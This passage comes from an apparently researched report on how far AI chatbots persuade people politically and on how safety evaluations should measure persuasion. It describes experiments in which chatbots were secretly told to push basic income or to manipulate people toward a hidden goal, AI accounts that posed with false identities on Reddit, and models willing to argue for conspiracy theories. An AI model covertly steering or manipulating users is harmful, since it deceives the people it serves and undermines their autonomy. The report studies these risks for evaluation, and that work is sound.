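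After eight weeks, the stealth group had moved 0.034 SD further towards the chatbot's side than people who had used the unmodified version. That is about 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100, with a plausible range from zero to about 2 points. The single open conversation had about ten times the effect (0.36 SD). On the question about $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments shifted support by 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The effect of the hidden arguments did not appear to grow in the weekly surveys.

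### Rare openings and weak arguments

This is partly because many people in the stealth group never encountered the subject. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of them. The researchers then added an economic news story to every user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. These changes nearly doubled the share, but 40% of the group still finished the experiment without the chatbot ever mentioning basic income to them.

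Most other political subjects would have offered even fewer opportunities for persuasion. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the service, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%. Economic problems came up in 1.8%, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%.

But rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the hidden arguments had been as persuasive as the open conversation, the average effect would have been:

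0.51 × 0.36 SD = 0.18 SD

The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. The arguments missed half the audience, which cut the effect roughly in half, and their weakness cut what remained by a factor of about five. Among the people they reached, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations.

The sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Length probably doesn't fully explain why the stealth conversations had a smaller effect. People who heard the chatbot argue its side did so in about 2.7 conversations on average, or nearly 150 words in total. If only the number of words mattered, they should have moved about two-thirds as far as people in the open conversation, but they moved about a fifth as far. Someone who has asked for help with a budget may skim past a remark about government policy without raising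 an objection that the chatbot could answer.

Some of the effect had probably also faded by the final survey. In the 24 hours before that survey, some participants had a conversation where basic income could come up naturally. Among them, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, about twice the figure for the whole sample. This is weak evidence, because the researchers found the pattern only after the experiment, and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from others. But it fits the fading that follow-up surveys have found after open conversations.

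Hearing the arguments more often didn't seem to make them more persuasive. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many chances they would give the chatbot to make its arguments. The third of people with the most predicted chances averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. This counts against the idea that small amounts of persuasion add up over time, at least when the amounts are this small.

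### Hidden arguments on a subject the user is discussing

The chatbot could persuade people without revealing its aim. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues secretly told it to argue that social media is good for mental health, and paid participants to discuss social media with it. A comparison group got a balanced account of the benefits and harms. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one. Three weeks later the difference was still 0.10 SD, but after nine weeks it was too small to detect.

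That effect was about two and a half times as large as the one the hidden remarks about basic income had on the people they reached, even though the comparison group also heard the case for social media. The ratio is only a rough guide because the subjects differ. The main difference was that people were already talking about social media, so the chatbot could argue at length without changing the subject. A company that wanted to influence its users secretly would therefore have its best chance when they asked about a disputed issue themselves.

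### What users noticed

People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (0.13 points higher on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (0.12 points). They were also less willing to recommend it (0.13 points) or to keep using it (0.14 points). Their trust in the service did not measurably fall.

These changes are small, but an operator that argued more forcefully would probably face larger ones. The open conversation had about ten times the effect on how much bias and persuasion people saw, measured in standard deviations. The researchers also took 437 messages that the stealth chatbot had answered by mentioning basic income, and generated new replies using the instructions for open persuasion. A model trained to predict which replies people like scored the stealth reply higher in 67% of cases.

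The experiment's effect may be larger than a company could achieve. Opinions on basic income should be easy to change, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more partisan issues or in a prominent election. They also paid people to use the chatbot and encouraged them to talk about economics.

A determined company's chatbot might be more persuasive than the one in the study for other reasons too. The researchers deliberately gave the model a restrained instruction, and they neither trained it to persuade nor steered it towards biased sources. Participants had used the service for only four weeks beforehand, and they knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. A company could also push its users towards the left or right in general, which would let it try to influence them on many more subjects but would also give outside auditors more chances to notice.

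The researchers planned a follow-up survey four weeks after the experiment ended, but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how long the effects of the hidden arguments or the open conversation last.

### What it costs to win a supporter

A campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has to pay people to talk to one, or advertise for volunteers. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 for each additional person who supports lower college fees for illegal immigrants, compared with $100 for advertisements. They call each additional supporter a "vote", but they measured opinions on that policy, not votes in an election.

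Their calculation uses four numbers:

cost per supporter = cost per contact ÷ (effect in the survey × share of that effect that survives outside it)

In one survey experiment, the chatbot and the video each raised support by about 5 percentage points, measured five weeks later. Campaign professionals quoted a price of 5 cents for one showing of an advertisement. The researchers assumed that only 1% of the video's effect would survive outside a survey, so the video would cost 0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100 per additional supporter. They assumed that the chatbot's whole effect would survive. A conversation with someone who answered an unpaid invitation on Meta cost $3.68, so the chatbot would cost 3.68 ÷ (0.05 × 1) = $74 per additional supporter.

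The chatbot looks cheaper only because of these unequal assumptions. The 1% was the lowest answer from the 12 experts the researchers consulted, whose median answer was 14%. The last column of the table is a recalculation that applies 14% to both methods, not a result that Chen and colleagues reported.

| Method | Cost per contact | Original estimate per supporter | Recalculated with 14% for both |
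|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, Meta invitation offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, participants from Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

Even if a chatbot kept its full effect outside the survey, it would be cheaper than advertisements only if they kept less than about 1.4% to 2.1% of theirs, depending on how the campaign found people to talk to. The comparison also depends on the price of advertising. At Google's listed prices, an advertisement that kept only 1% of its effect would cost $5 to $16 per supporter, still less than any of the chatbot estimates.

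Chen and colleagues deliberately chose a low figure for the video's effect because field experiments often find very small effects from advertising and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They also acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. Their estimate is therefore most useful as a favourable case for chatbots.

The recalculation is also uncertain. The experts were judging a YouTube advertisement, not a chatbot, and were asked about its effect one day later, whereas the calculation uses an effect measured after five weeks. Someone who chooses to open a chat might pay closer attention than a YouTube viewer. But the people who came from Meta engaged less than the paid survey participants did. When the researchers offered a dollar for a chat, 59% of the people who opened one wrote nothing. These figures come from the May 2025 version of the study, and the estimates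 published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026 may differ.

The assumptions also change which method could win more supporters in total. Chen and colleagues estimate that a month of YouTube advertising would win 21,000 supporters, and that inviting 130 million Americans to chat through Meta would win 57,000. If 14% is assumed for both, the advertising would win about 294,000 and the chats about 8,000.

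With the 14% assumption, the cost would also be about $7 per supporter for a company that has its own popular chatbot and pays only about five cents for computing. But this assumes people would have an open political conversation with the chatbot, and getting people to do that proved very difficult in the field experiment.

### How often people ask about elections

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published the most detailed figures on how often people discuss politics with a chatbot. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week in late September. Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day, and its *Elections and AI in 2024* covers that year's presidential election. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* uses data that Anthropic released for April and May 2026.

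| Period | Conversations or use counted | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Election-related use of all the company's products | Under 0.5% |
| Weeks before the November 2024 election | Election-related use of all the company's products | Just over 1% |
| April and May 2026 | American conversations mainly about politics and public records | About 0.5% |
| Late September 2026 | American conversations about elections or voting | 0.51% |
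| Late September 2026 | American conversations that touched on politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Election Day 2026 | American conversations about elections or voting | Over 5% |
| Election Day 2026 | American conversations that touched on politics | About 10% |

The September figures support the view that political conversations are rare. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 2% of those about elections. Free Systems found a similar share in the spring, when about 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. On the service that Velez and colleagues built, 0.74% of conversations in August and September were about the midterms.

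By Election Day, the share of conversations about elections or voting was about ten times as high as in September. The timing matters because most of the effect of a September conversation may have faded by November. Primaries also increase political use, but by less. Free Systems compared eight states that voted in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of conversations that were political by about 20%.

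The share of conversations about an election also understates the share of people who have one. If someone has 100 conversations before an election, each with a 0.51% chance of being about it, the chance that at least one is about it is 1 − 0.9949¹⁰⁰, or about 40%. The true share of users is likely to be lower, because a few people interested in politics probably account for many of these conversations. The company's figures don't show how many different people asked about the election.

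They also do not show what happens on other chatbots, whose users may have different interests. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey which found that about half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users say they search for information with them. Someone who searches for information about a candidate may be influenced by the answer without asking for advice.

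### Voters who want advice

Most people who asked Claude about the midterms wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood on an issue. But Anthropic reports that people were much more likely to want help deciding when they asked about less prominent contests, such as elections for judges and ballot measures.

This weakens the argument that people who discuss politics with chatbots are mostly committed partisans whose minds are hard to change, because a voter who follows national politics closely may know nothing about the candidates for a county court. If chatbots, like the campaign contacts Kalla and Broockman studied, have more effect on ballot measures than in general elections, then people are asking for advice most often in the contests where it could influence them most.

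Chatbots can give direct voting advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for strategic options in a mayoral primary because she wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of Nithya Raman, a city council member. Claude was suggesting how to reach a goal she had already chosen, so this was not an attempt to change her politics. But the advice may have decided her vote, and a chatbot with a hidden preference between the two Democrats could have given the same kind of answer to favor one of them.

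The chatbots in the persuasion experiments argued for a side that the researchers had chosen, so the experiments don't measure the effect of ordinary chatbot advice. No experiment described here randomly assigned undecided voters to get advice from an ordinary chatbot and then measured how they voted. Such advice could also do harm without persuading anyone. McQue reports that chatbots got facts about voting wrong, and a person who goes to the polls on the wrong day can lose their vote.

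### Campaigns that text voters

Some campaigns in the 2026 midterms tried to start the conversations themselves. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) explains that a person usually writes the first text message, and an AI model takes over if the voter replies. Persuasion is only one of the aims. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), the chatbots also record what voters care about, and one Democratic candidate in West Virginia used them mainly to make people feel listened to.

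The companies that sell these services have released some results. Vector Political told NPR about its work in the first half of 2026. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* covers a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, and CMOtech US reports on a campaign focused on Washington.

| Campaign or company | Messages or voters | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Political | 2.5 million messages | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations |
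| Wisconsin Supreme Court race | Over 1 million voters | Over 10,000 conversations in under three weeks |
| Washington-focused campaign | Nearly 71,000 messages | 2% replied |

Vector Political also said that 5% to 10% of people reply, which seems too high for 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million messages. The figures fit if the company counts only longer exchanges as conversations, because it said that 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more messages. That would be 0.5% to 2% of everyone contacted.

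Chen and colleagues' results on Meta were close to this rate of about 1%. Their unpaid invitation reached 14,523 accounts and led to 55 conversations, or 0.4%. When they offered a dollar, 0.9% of the people who saw the offer had a conversation of at least two messages. Strangers seem reluctant to discuss politics with a chatbot, whether invited by text or in a feed, even for a small payment.

Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and has 10,000 conversations. If each conversation raises support by 5 percentage points, as in the long-term result of the tuition experiment, the campaign gains 500 supporters. If each has the full 21-point effect of the open conversation about basic income, it gains 2,100, or about one for every 480 people contacted. This could decide a very close local election. The chatbots probably did not decide the Wisconsin election, because the candidate they supported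 won by a large margin.

Response rates may fall as more campaigns use AI agents to text voters. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* notes that many voters already ignore campaign texts and that Apple and other companies have made them easier to filter out. NPR reports that California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose in the first message that the voter is talking to a machine. This may not make the conversations much less persuasive, since people in the tuition experiment changed their minds just as much when the chatbot said it was an AI.

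### What the midterm results can show

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. Tadepalli argues that if AI were changing many minds, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

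The election result doesn't show how much difference AI made, because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without it. A polling error is also a poor measure of persuasion. If an advertisement changes someone's mind in September, the October polls already include that change. They would miss only persuasion in the last few days. And if a campaign uses AI to make an advertisement it would otherwise have filmed, the result depends on whether the AI version is better than the filmed one would have been, not on whether AI can persuade.

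Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is good evidence that cheap AI text does not automatically attract an audience, but it shows little about how persuasive the text would have been if people had read it.

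The low response to campaign chatbots is the strongest part of the case because it directly measures an obstacle to persuasion. It suggests that persuasive conversations with strangers are hard to start, but not that AI has no persuasive effect outside experiments.

### People who invite an argument

On some forums, people ask to have their minds changed. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI accounts on one of them, Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where users had raised the topics themselves and were listening unpaid. Those conditions, and the secrecy, may help explain why the AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users, a figure Linch cites. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

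The test is the clearest exception to the finding that persuasive conversations are difficult to start, but its results are hard to generalise. People who post on such a forum have said that they are open to changing their minds, unlike most people who see a political post. A percentile also only compares the accounts with other users, so if most comments on the forum change nobody's mind, an account could rank very high while persuading only a small share of the people it answered. The false identities make it harder to tell how much of the success came from the arguments, because a reader might give more weight to a comment about sexual violence from someone who claims to be a survivor.

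The test also shows how easily an AI model can join a conversation already under way. A campaign that looked for such discussions would not need to persuade strangers to open a chat. It would still depend on the forum's moderators not noticing its accounts, and forums like this one are a small part of what people read.

### Chatbots inside feeds

On X, users can mention Grok in a reply to a post, often to ask whether the post is true, and Grok answers in public. The person who asks chooses the subject and can argue with the answer, as in a private chat. Thousands of other users may see the same exchange only as a static post in their feeds.

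Chatbots that reply publicly on social media avoid some of the obstacles that private chatbots face, because the user has already raised politics and the platform supplies an audience. Even a very weak effect on readers could matter more than a strong effect on the person who asked. If a reply moved that person by 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100 and moved each of 10,000 onlookers by 0.05 points, the onlookers' total movement would be 500 points, a hundred times that of the person who asked.

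Onlookers see the chatbot answer an objection that may not be their own, as do people who read a transcript of someone else's conversation. Onlookers also see likes and other people's replies, which might make the answer more or less convincing. None of the experiments described here tested public exchanges, so the size of the effect on onlookers and on the people the chatbot is answering is unknown.

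Public replies are easier to check than private ones. Grok's claims about South Africa in May 2025 appeared in replies that anyone on X could read, and people noticed quickly because the claims had nothing to do with the questions. A consistent slant in answers to political questions would be harder to spot, since each answer would at least be on topic.

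## What a safety evaluation of conversational persuasion should report

OpenAI, Google and xAI test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They disagree about whether to test how persuasive it is, and there is no standard way to measure this.

### What companies and governments test now

OpenAI used to rate persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Its recent models had reached the "medium" risk level by April 2025, when the company dropped persuasion from these tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and immediate or impossible to undo. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks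 and AI that improves itself met these criteria. OpenAI handles persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

The announcement doesn't specify which criterion persuasion fails to meet. Researchers can measure persuasion with randomised trials. It usually works slowly, and people can change their minds back, but an election result stands even if they do. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a research category, the company's label for risks it is still learning to assess. A RAND Europe researcher told Fortune (2025) that the company might now see persuasion as an issue for society and regulators. Rules and investigations can limit misuse, but they don't measure whether the next model is more persuasive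 than the last.

Google tests its models for "harmful manipulation", and its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold above which a model would need extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and if this would probably add to the severe harm expected in a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and puts no number on "substantially", so a chatbot that moves opinions by 10 points out of 100 in an experiment could fall on either side.

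Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation among the four main risks it covers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section of about 15 pages on manipulation, which includes testing by outsiders and is longer than the sections on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also has a section on manipulation.

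Akbulut and colleagues explain that both the EU's AI Act and the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI define harmful manipulation mainly by its results. The Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm to participants, so an evaluator has to measure small, harmless changes and judge whether they could become serious outside the experiment.

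The UK AI Security Institute includes "human influence" among its six areas of research. Over two years, it has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. The work goes beyond political opinions, and Gausen also mentions deception and addictive relationships with chatbots in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*.

### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues describe how Google tests a model for manipulation, expanding on results that the company first released with Gemini 3 Pro. They recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Each person considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two dietary supplements, and rated their initial view from 0 to 100.

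About a third of the participants then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked for at least five turns to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to put more money into the riskier fund. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

Afterwards, people could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The funds, supplements and charities were all fictitious, and the researchers said so at the end. The table compares the chatbot's results with those of the cards.

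| Result | Public policy | Investment | Supplements |
|---|---|---|---|
| People changed sides | Both versions ahead | Both versions ahead | Only the manipulative version ahead |
| People's existing view grew stronger | Both versions ahead | Both ahead, the manipulative version by more | The version without manipulative instructions behind |
| People signed a petition or asked for expert advice | Both versions ahead | No clear difference | No clear difference |
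| People committed money | No clear difference | Both versions ahead | No clear difference |

A company that tested only investment advice would conclude that Gemini is much better than a one-sided text at changing minds, but if it tested only supplements, it might see little to worry about. Part of this contrast may come from the cards, which were unusually persuasive in the supplement experiments, where the researchers presented them as focus group reviews. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because of Gemini's safeguards on medical topics.

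Results from India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Participants in India were more likely to commit money or commit to an action in the policy and supplement experiments, even though their existing views strengthened less often.

### Why the look of an argument is a poor test

Older tests often asked people to rate how persuasive a text seemed, as OpenAI did for its o1 model. Such ratings don't reliably track changes in opinion, so a company that relied on them could release a more persuasive model without seeing any change in the ratings.

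Counting manipulative tactics can mislead in a similar way. Akbulut and colleagues had an AI model check Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked Gemini to be manipulative and in 8.8% when they hadn't. Yet Gemini changed people's opinions about policy to a similar degree in both cases.

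People were less likely to move towards Gemini's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for how many they examined. A chatbot may also appeal to fear because the person is already resisting.

The count is still worth publishing, because a company should want to know that its model uses such tactics unprompted in one in eleven replies. But the count only describes the model's behavior, and only a trial with people can measure how that behavior affects them.

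### The system and the dose

An evaluation should identify the exact version of the model, because the persuasive effects of two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. It should publish the instructions given to the model, because telling GPT-5 to use facts nearly halved its effect. It should also report any training for persuasion, because using a reward model added 2.32 points to the effect of open models.

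The share of requests that a model refuses can change the result just as much. In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, on immigration and the minimum wage, no chatbot refused to argue its side. Refusal rates vary more on more extreme subjects. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that four leading models tested in August 2025 nearly always tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories. On plainly harmful topics, even the model that tried least often did so in about a quarter of cases. In a later test, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried on plainly harmful topics, but Gemini had got worse.

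A safety evaluation should report, for each topic, how often the chatbot refuses to argue and how far it moves people when it agrees. A chatbot that refuses half the time and otherwise moves people by 10 points has an average effect of 5 points, the same as one that never refuses and moves people by 5. But anyone who got around the first chatbot's refusals would have the more persuasive one.

Evaluators should also describe what the chatbot knows about the person and how long the person has used it. Giving the chatbot personal data has so far made little difference to persuasion in large experiments, but most of those used a chatbot that was unfamiliar to participants. During the four weeks before Velez and colleagues began their persuasion experiment, users' average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, a small increase that a test with first-time users would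 miss.

An evaluation should report the dose of persuasion people received, measured in turns, minutes, words and checkable claims. Dose matters because the AI's lead over champion debaters disappeared when researchers limited the AI to human length and speed. The evaluation should count each side's words separately. In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, a typical participant wrote 68 words and the chatbot wrote 614, so these conversations were more like a lecture with questions than a discussion between equals.

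Where people can leave early, an evaluation should report the distribution of conversation lengths as well as the average. Two chatbots might both average seven turns, even though almost everyone stays for seven with the first, while half leave after two and half stay for twelve with the second. The second would persuade far fewer people outside a paid study if those who left early had heard almost none of its argument.

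### The comparison and the outcome

Each comparison group measures something different. A placebo conversation shows how much the chatbot changes opinions in total. A static text with the same claims and length shows how much the back-and-forth adds. A real advertisement or a skilled human shows whether the chatbot is more persuasive than what campaigns already have. In the conspiracy experiment with GPT-5.2, the conversation reduced belief by about 13 points more than a placebo but by only about 3 points more than a single message, so the choice of comparison alone could greatly change how dangerous the same chatbot looks.

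The choice of baseline is especially important for Google's threshold, which concerns harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Comparison with a placebo can't show that extra harm, because a campaign without AI would still have canvassers and advertisements. A text written by GPT-4o is also the wrong baseline for this purpose, although it is a good one for finding out what conversation adds.

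An evaluation should report the average attitude shift in points and the share of people who changed sides. It should also measure at least one real action, because the strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign a petition. It should include a fact-check of the chatbot's claims, since the most persuasive versions in the British experiments got almost 30% of theirs wrong, and a follow-up at least a month later, since much of the effect on policy opinions fades.

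### The people and the issue

A chatbot can be more persuasive in one direction than the other. Velez and colleagues' open conversation moved supporters of basic income by 0.42 standard deviations when it argued against the policy, but moved opponents by 0.22 when it argued in favor. A government worried about attacks on a popular policy would miss that difference if it saw only an average. Evaluators should record people's initial views and report each direction separately.

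Evaluators should also report how firmly people already hold opinions on the issue they tested, and why they chose it. Researchers often pick obscure issues on purpose, so that there is some persuasion to study. Results from these issues may not carry over to a presidential race. A useful evaluation would include at least one obscure issue and one on which most people have made up their minds.

An evaluation should report the dropout rate for each group, because people may quit a conversation more often than they quit reading a text, as parents did in the vaccine trial. If the people who quit were the ones the chatbot annoyed, analyzing only those who stayed would make it look more persuasive than it was.

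### What participants know

People might resist persuasion if they know it comes from an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Each participant read an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the message to an expert AI model, a human policy expert, or nobody.

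Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. This rise differed by 0.11 points between the AI label and no label, and by 1.04 points between the AI label and the human label. Either difference could be chance. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so the differences weren't small because people missed the label. Older people may be an exception, since their support rose about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

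Gallegos and colleagues designed the experiment to detect a difference of 3 points, so a label could still have a smaller effect. They also described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some distrust. But the tuition experiment, in which the chatbot sometimes claimed to be human, supports the conclusion that labels do little to reduce persuasion. The EU's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content. These labels may be worth having for the sake of honesty, but there is little reason to expect them to protect people from persuasion.

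Warnings did not clearly weaken the effect of conversations about conspiracy theories, or remove the advantage of personality-matched advertisements. Noticing bias does not seem to be much of a defence either. The open conversation about basic income made the chatbot seem far more biased than the hidden arguments did, but it was also far more persuasive. The people who noticed the bias may still have been the ones who resisted. An evaluator could check this by measuring perceived bias before asking the final opinion question.

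A report should state whether participants knew they were talking to an AI, whether they knew its aim, and what cover story the researchers used. A result from people who believed they were testing an investment service may not apply to people who know a campaign is contacting them.

### How often it would happen

None of these measurements shows how many people would have such a conversation. Even researchers who build a chatbot for the purpose can misjudge this. Velez and colleagues expected almost everyone in the stealth group to encounter an argument about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then changed the service to encourage economic topics, and the share eventually reached 60%. At the pace of the two weeks before the change, reaching that share would have taken 11 more weeks.

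For each disputed subject, companies could use the records they already have to publish the share of users who discuss it, how long they discuss it, and whether the user or the chatbot raised it. These figures should cover the weeks before elections as well as ordinary weeks, since political use rises sharply as an election approaches.

A model that nobody has used yet has no such records. Its developer can start with the previous model's records and replace them with the new model's own a few months after release.

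### The list applied to one study

The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are among the most thorough a company has published, but the paper's main text omits several items that a safety evaluation should report.

| Item | What the main text reports |
|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Instructions | A hidden goal, with or without manipulative tactics |
| Refusals | Not given |
| Memory and personal data | Highly personalised manipulation left to future research |
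| Turns | At least five; no average |
| Minutes, words and claims | Not given |
| Comparison | One-sided cards; no placebo, advertisement or human persuader |
| Attitudes | Odds of changing sides or of holding a view more strongly |
| Actions | Petitions, requests for advice, and bonus money for fictitious causes or products |
| Accuracy of claims | Not given |
| Later follow-up | None described |
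| People | 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India, with their initial views |
| Dropout | Not given |
| What participants knew | Cover stories during the experiment and an explanation afterwards |
| Exposure in ordinary use | Not measured |

The study covers a wider range of actions, subjects and countries than most persuasion research. Its largest gap is that it doesn't report how many words or claims participants received. The researchers suggest that talking to Gemini may have helped people engage with the technical details of the investment funds, but without those counts, a reader can't tell whether the conversation worked better than the cards or just contained more information.

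Odds ratios also make the size of the effects hard to judge. If the odds of changing sides double, the share of people who do so might rise from 1% to 2%, or from 33% to 50%. These increases would have very different consequences in an election. Reporting the underlying shares, or an average shift in points, would make the results easier to compare with other trials.

Google has released the materials for repeating the experiments, so other researchers could fill some of these gaps. King (2026) warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. She says Google plans to study audio, video and AI agents, and is exploring how to test deeply held personal beliefs ethically.

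### Are trials with people too slow?

Companies now improve their models so often that a full trial of every version may be impractical. OpenAI makes this point about safety testing in general, and says it has built automated evaluations to keep up, alongside slower investigations by experts.

Google included results from its human experiments in the Gemini 3 Pro model card, so at least one company has run such trials on a release schedule. Academic research takes longer. Chen, Kalla and Le tested GPT-5 about three months after its release and published the results four months later, in March 2026. Much of this delay comes from waiting for a model to become public and then writing a paper, whereas a developer has the model before its release.

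The trial can be quick and fairly cheap. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed about 500 people per label to detect a difference of 3 points, and the spread of answers in the conspiracy experiments implies about 820 per group. Comparing a new model with its predecessor would therefore take between 1,000 and 1,640 conversations. At the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid on Prolific, participants would cost less than $4,000. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take nine times as many people and cost up to about $35,000, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models. Velez and colleagues collected 2,566 final surveys, each including a chat, in five days from participants they had already enrolled.

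Some versions need less testing than others. Google's framework requires a full assessment before the first release of a new frontier model, and allows lighter checks to decide whether a later version has changed enough to need another full assessment. For persuasion, the full assessment could be a short trial comparing the new model with a placebo, a matched text and the previous model. The one-month follow-up would have to come after release. If it showed that the effects lasted unusually long, the company could still change the model's safeguards.

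### Could simulated users replace people?

Researchers can use an AI model to simulate a voter and estimate how far an argument changes the simulated voter's opinion. Running thousands of these conversations would take only hours. Because nobody would be at risk, researchers could also test lies and threats that they could never use on people.

Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations in which an AI model took the participant's place. Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in these than in conversations with people, whether or not the researchers had asked it to manipulate. They think this is probably because simulated participants interact differently. A company that relied on the simulation would have overestimated how often its model manipulates people.

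That error concerns the chatbot's behaviour. Predicting whether listeners will change their minds is harder, and campaign professionals do little better than chance at guessing which messages will persuade. The reward model in the British experiments suggests that some prediction is possible, since it learned to pick replies that made open models more persuasive. But it was trained on tens of thousands of conversations with real people, and it only had to rank possible replies, whereas a safety evaluation has to estimate how far people would change their views.

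Evaluations could rely more on simulated users if the simulations correctly predicted the results of trials in advance. The experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le would be a demanding test, because a good simulation should predict their finding that asking GPT-5 for facts makes it less persuasive, which contradicts earlier research. Another test would be whether simulated Indian and British participants differ as the real ones did. The trials would have to be unpublished, since a model's training data may include published results.

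Even a simulation that passed could fail on the next chatbot if that chatbot persuaded people in a new way. For now, simulated users are best suited to narrowing down which instructions and versions to test on people. Developers would also need to test on people a random sample of the versions the simulation rated as harmless, because otherwise they would not find the harmful ones it missed.
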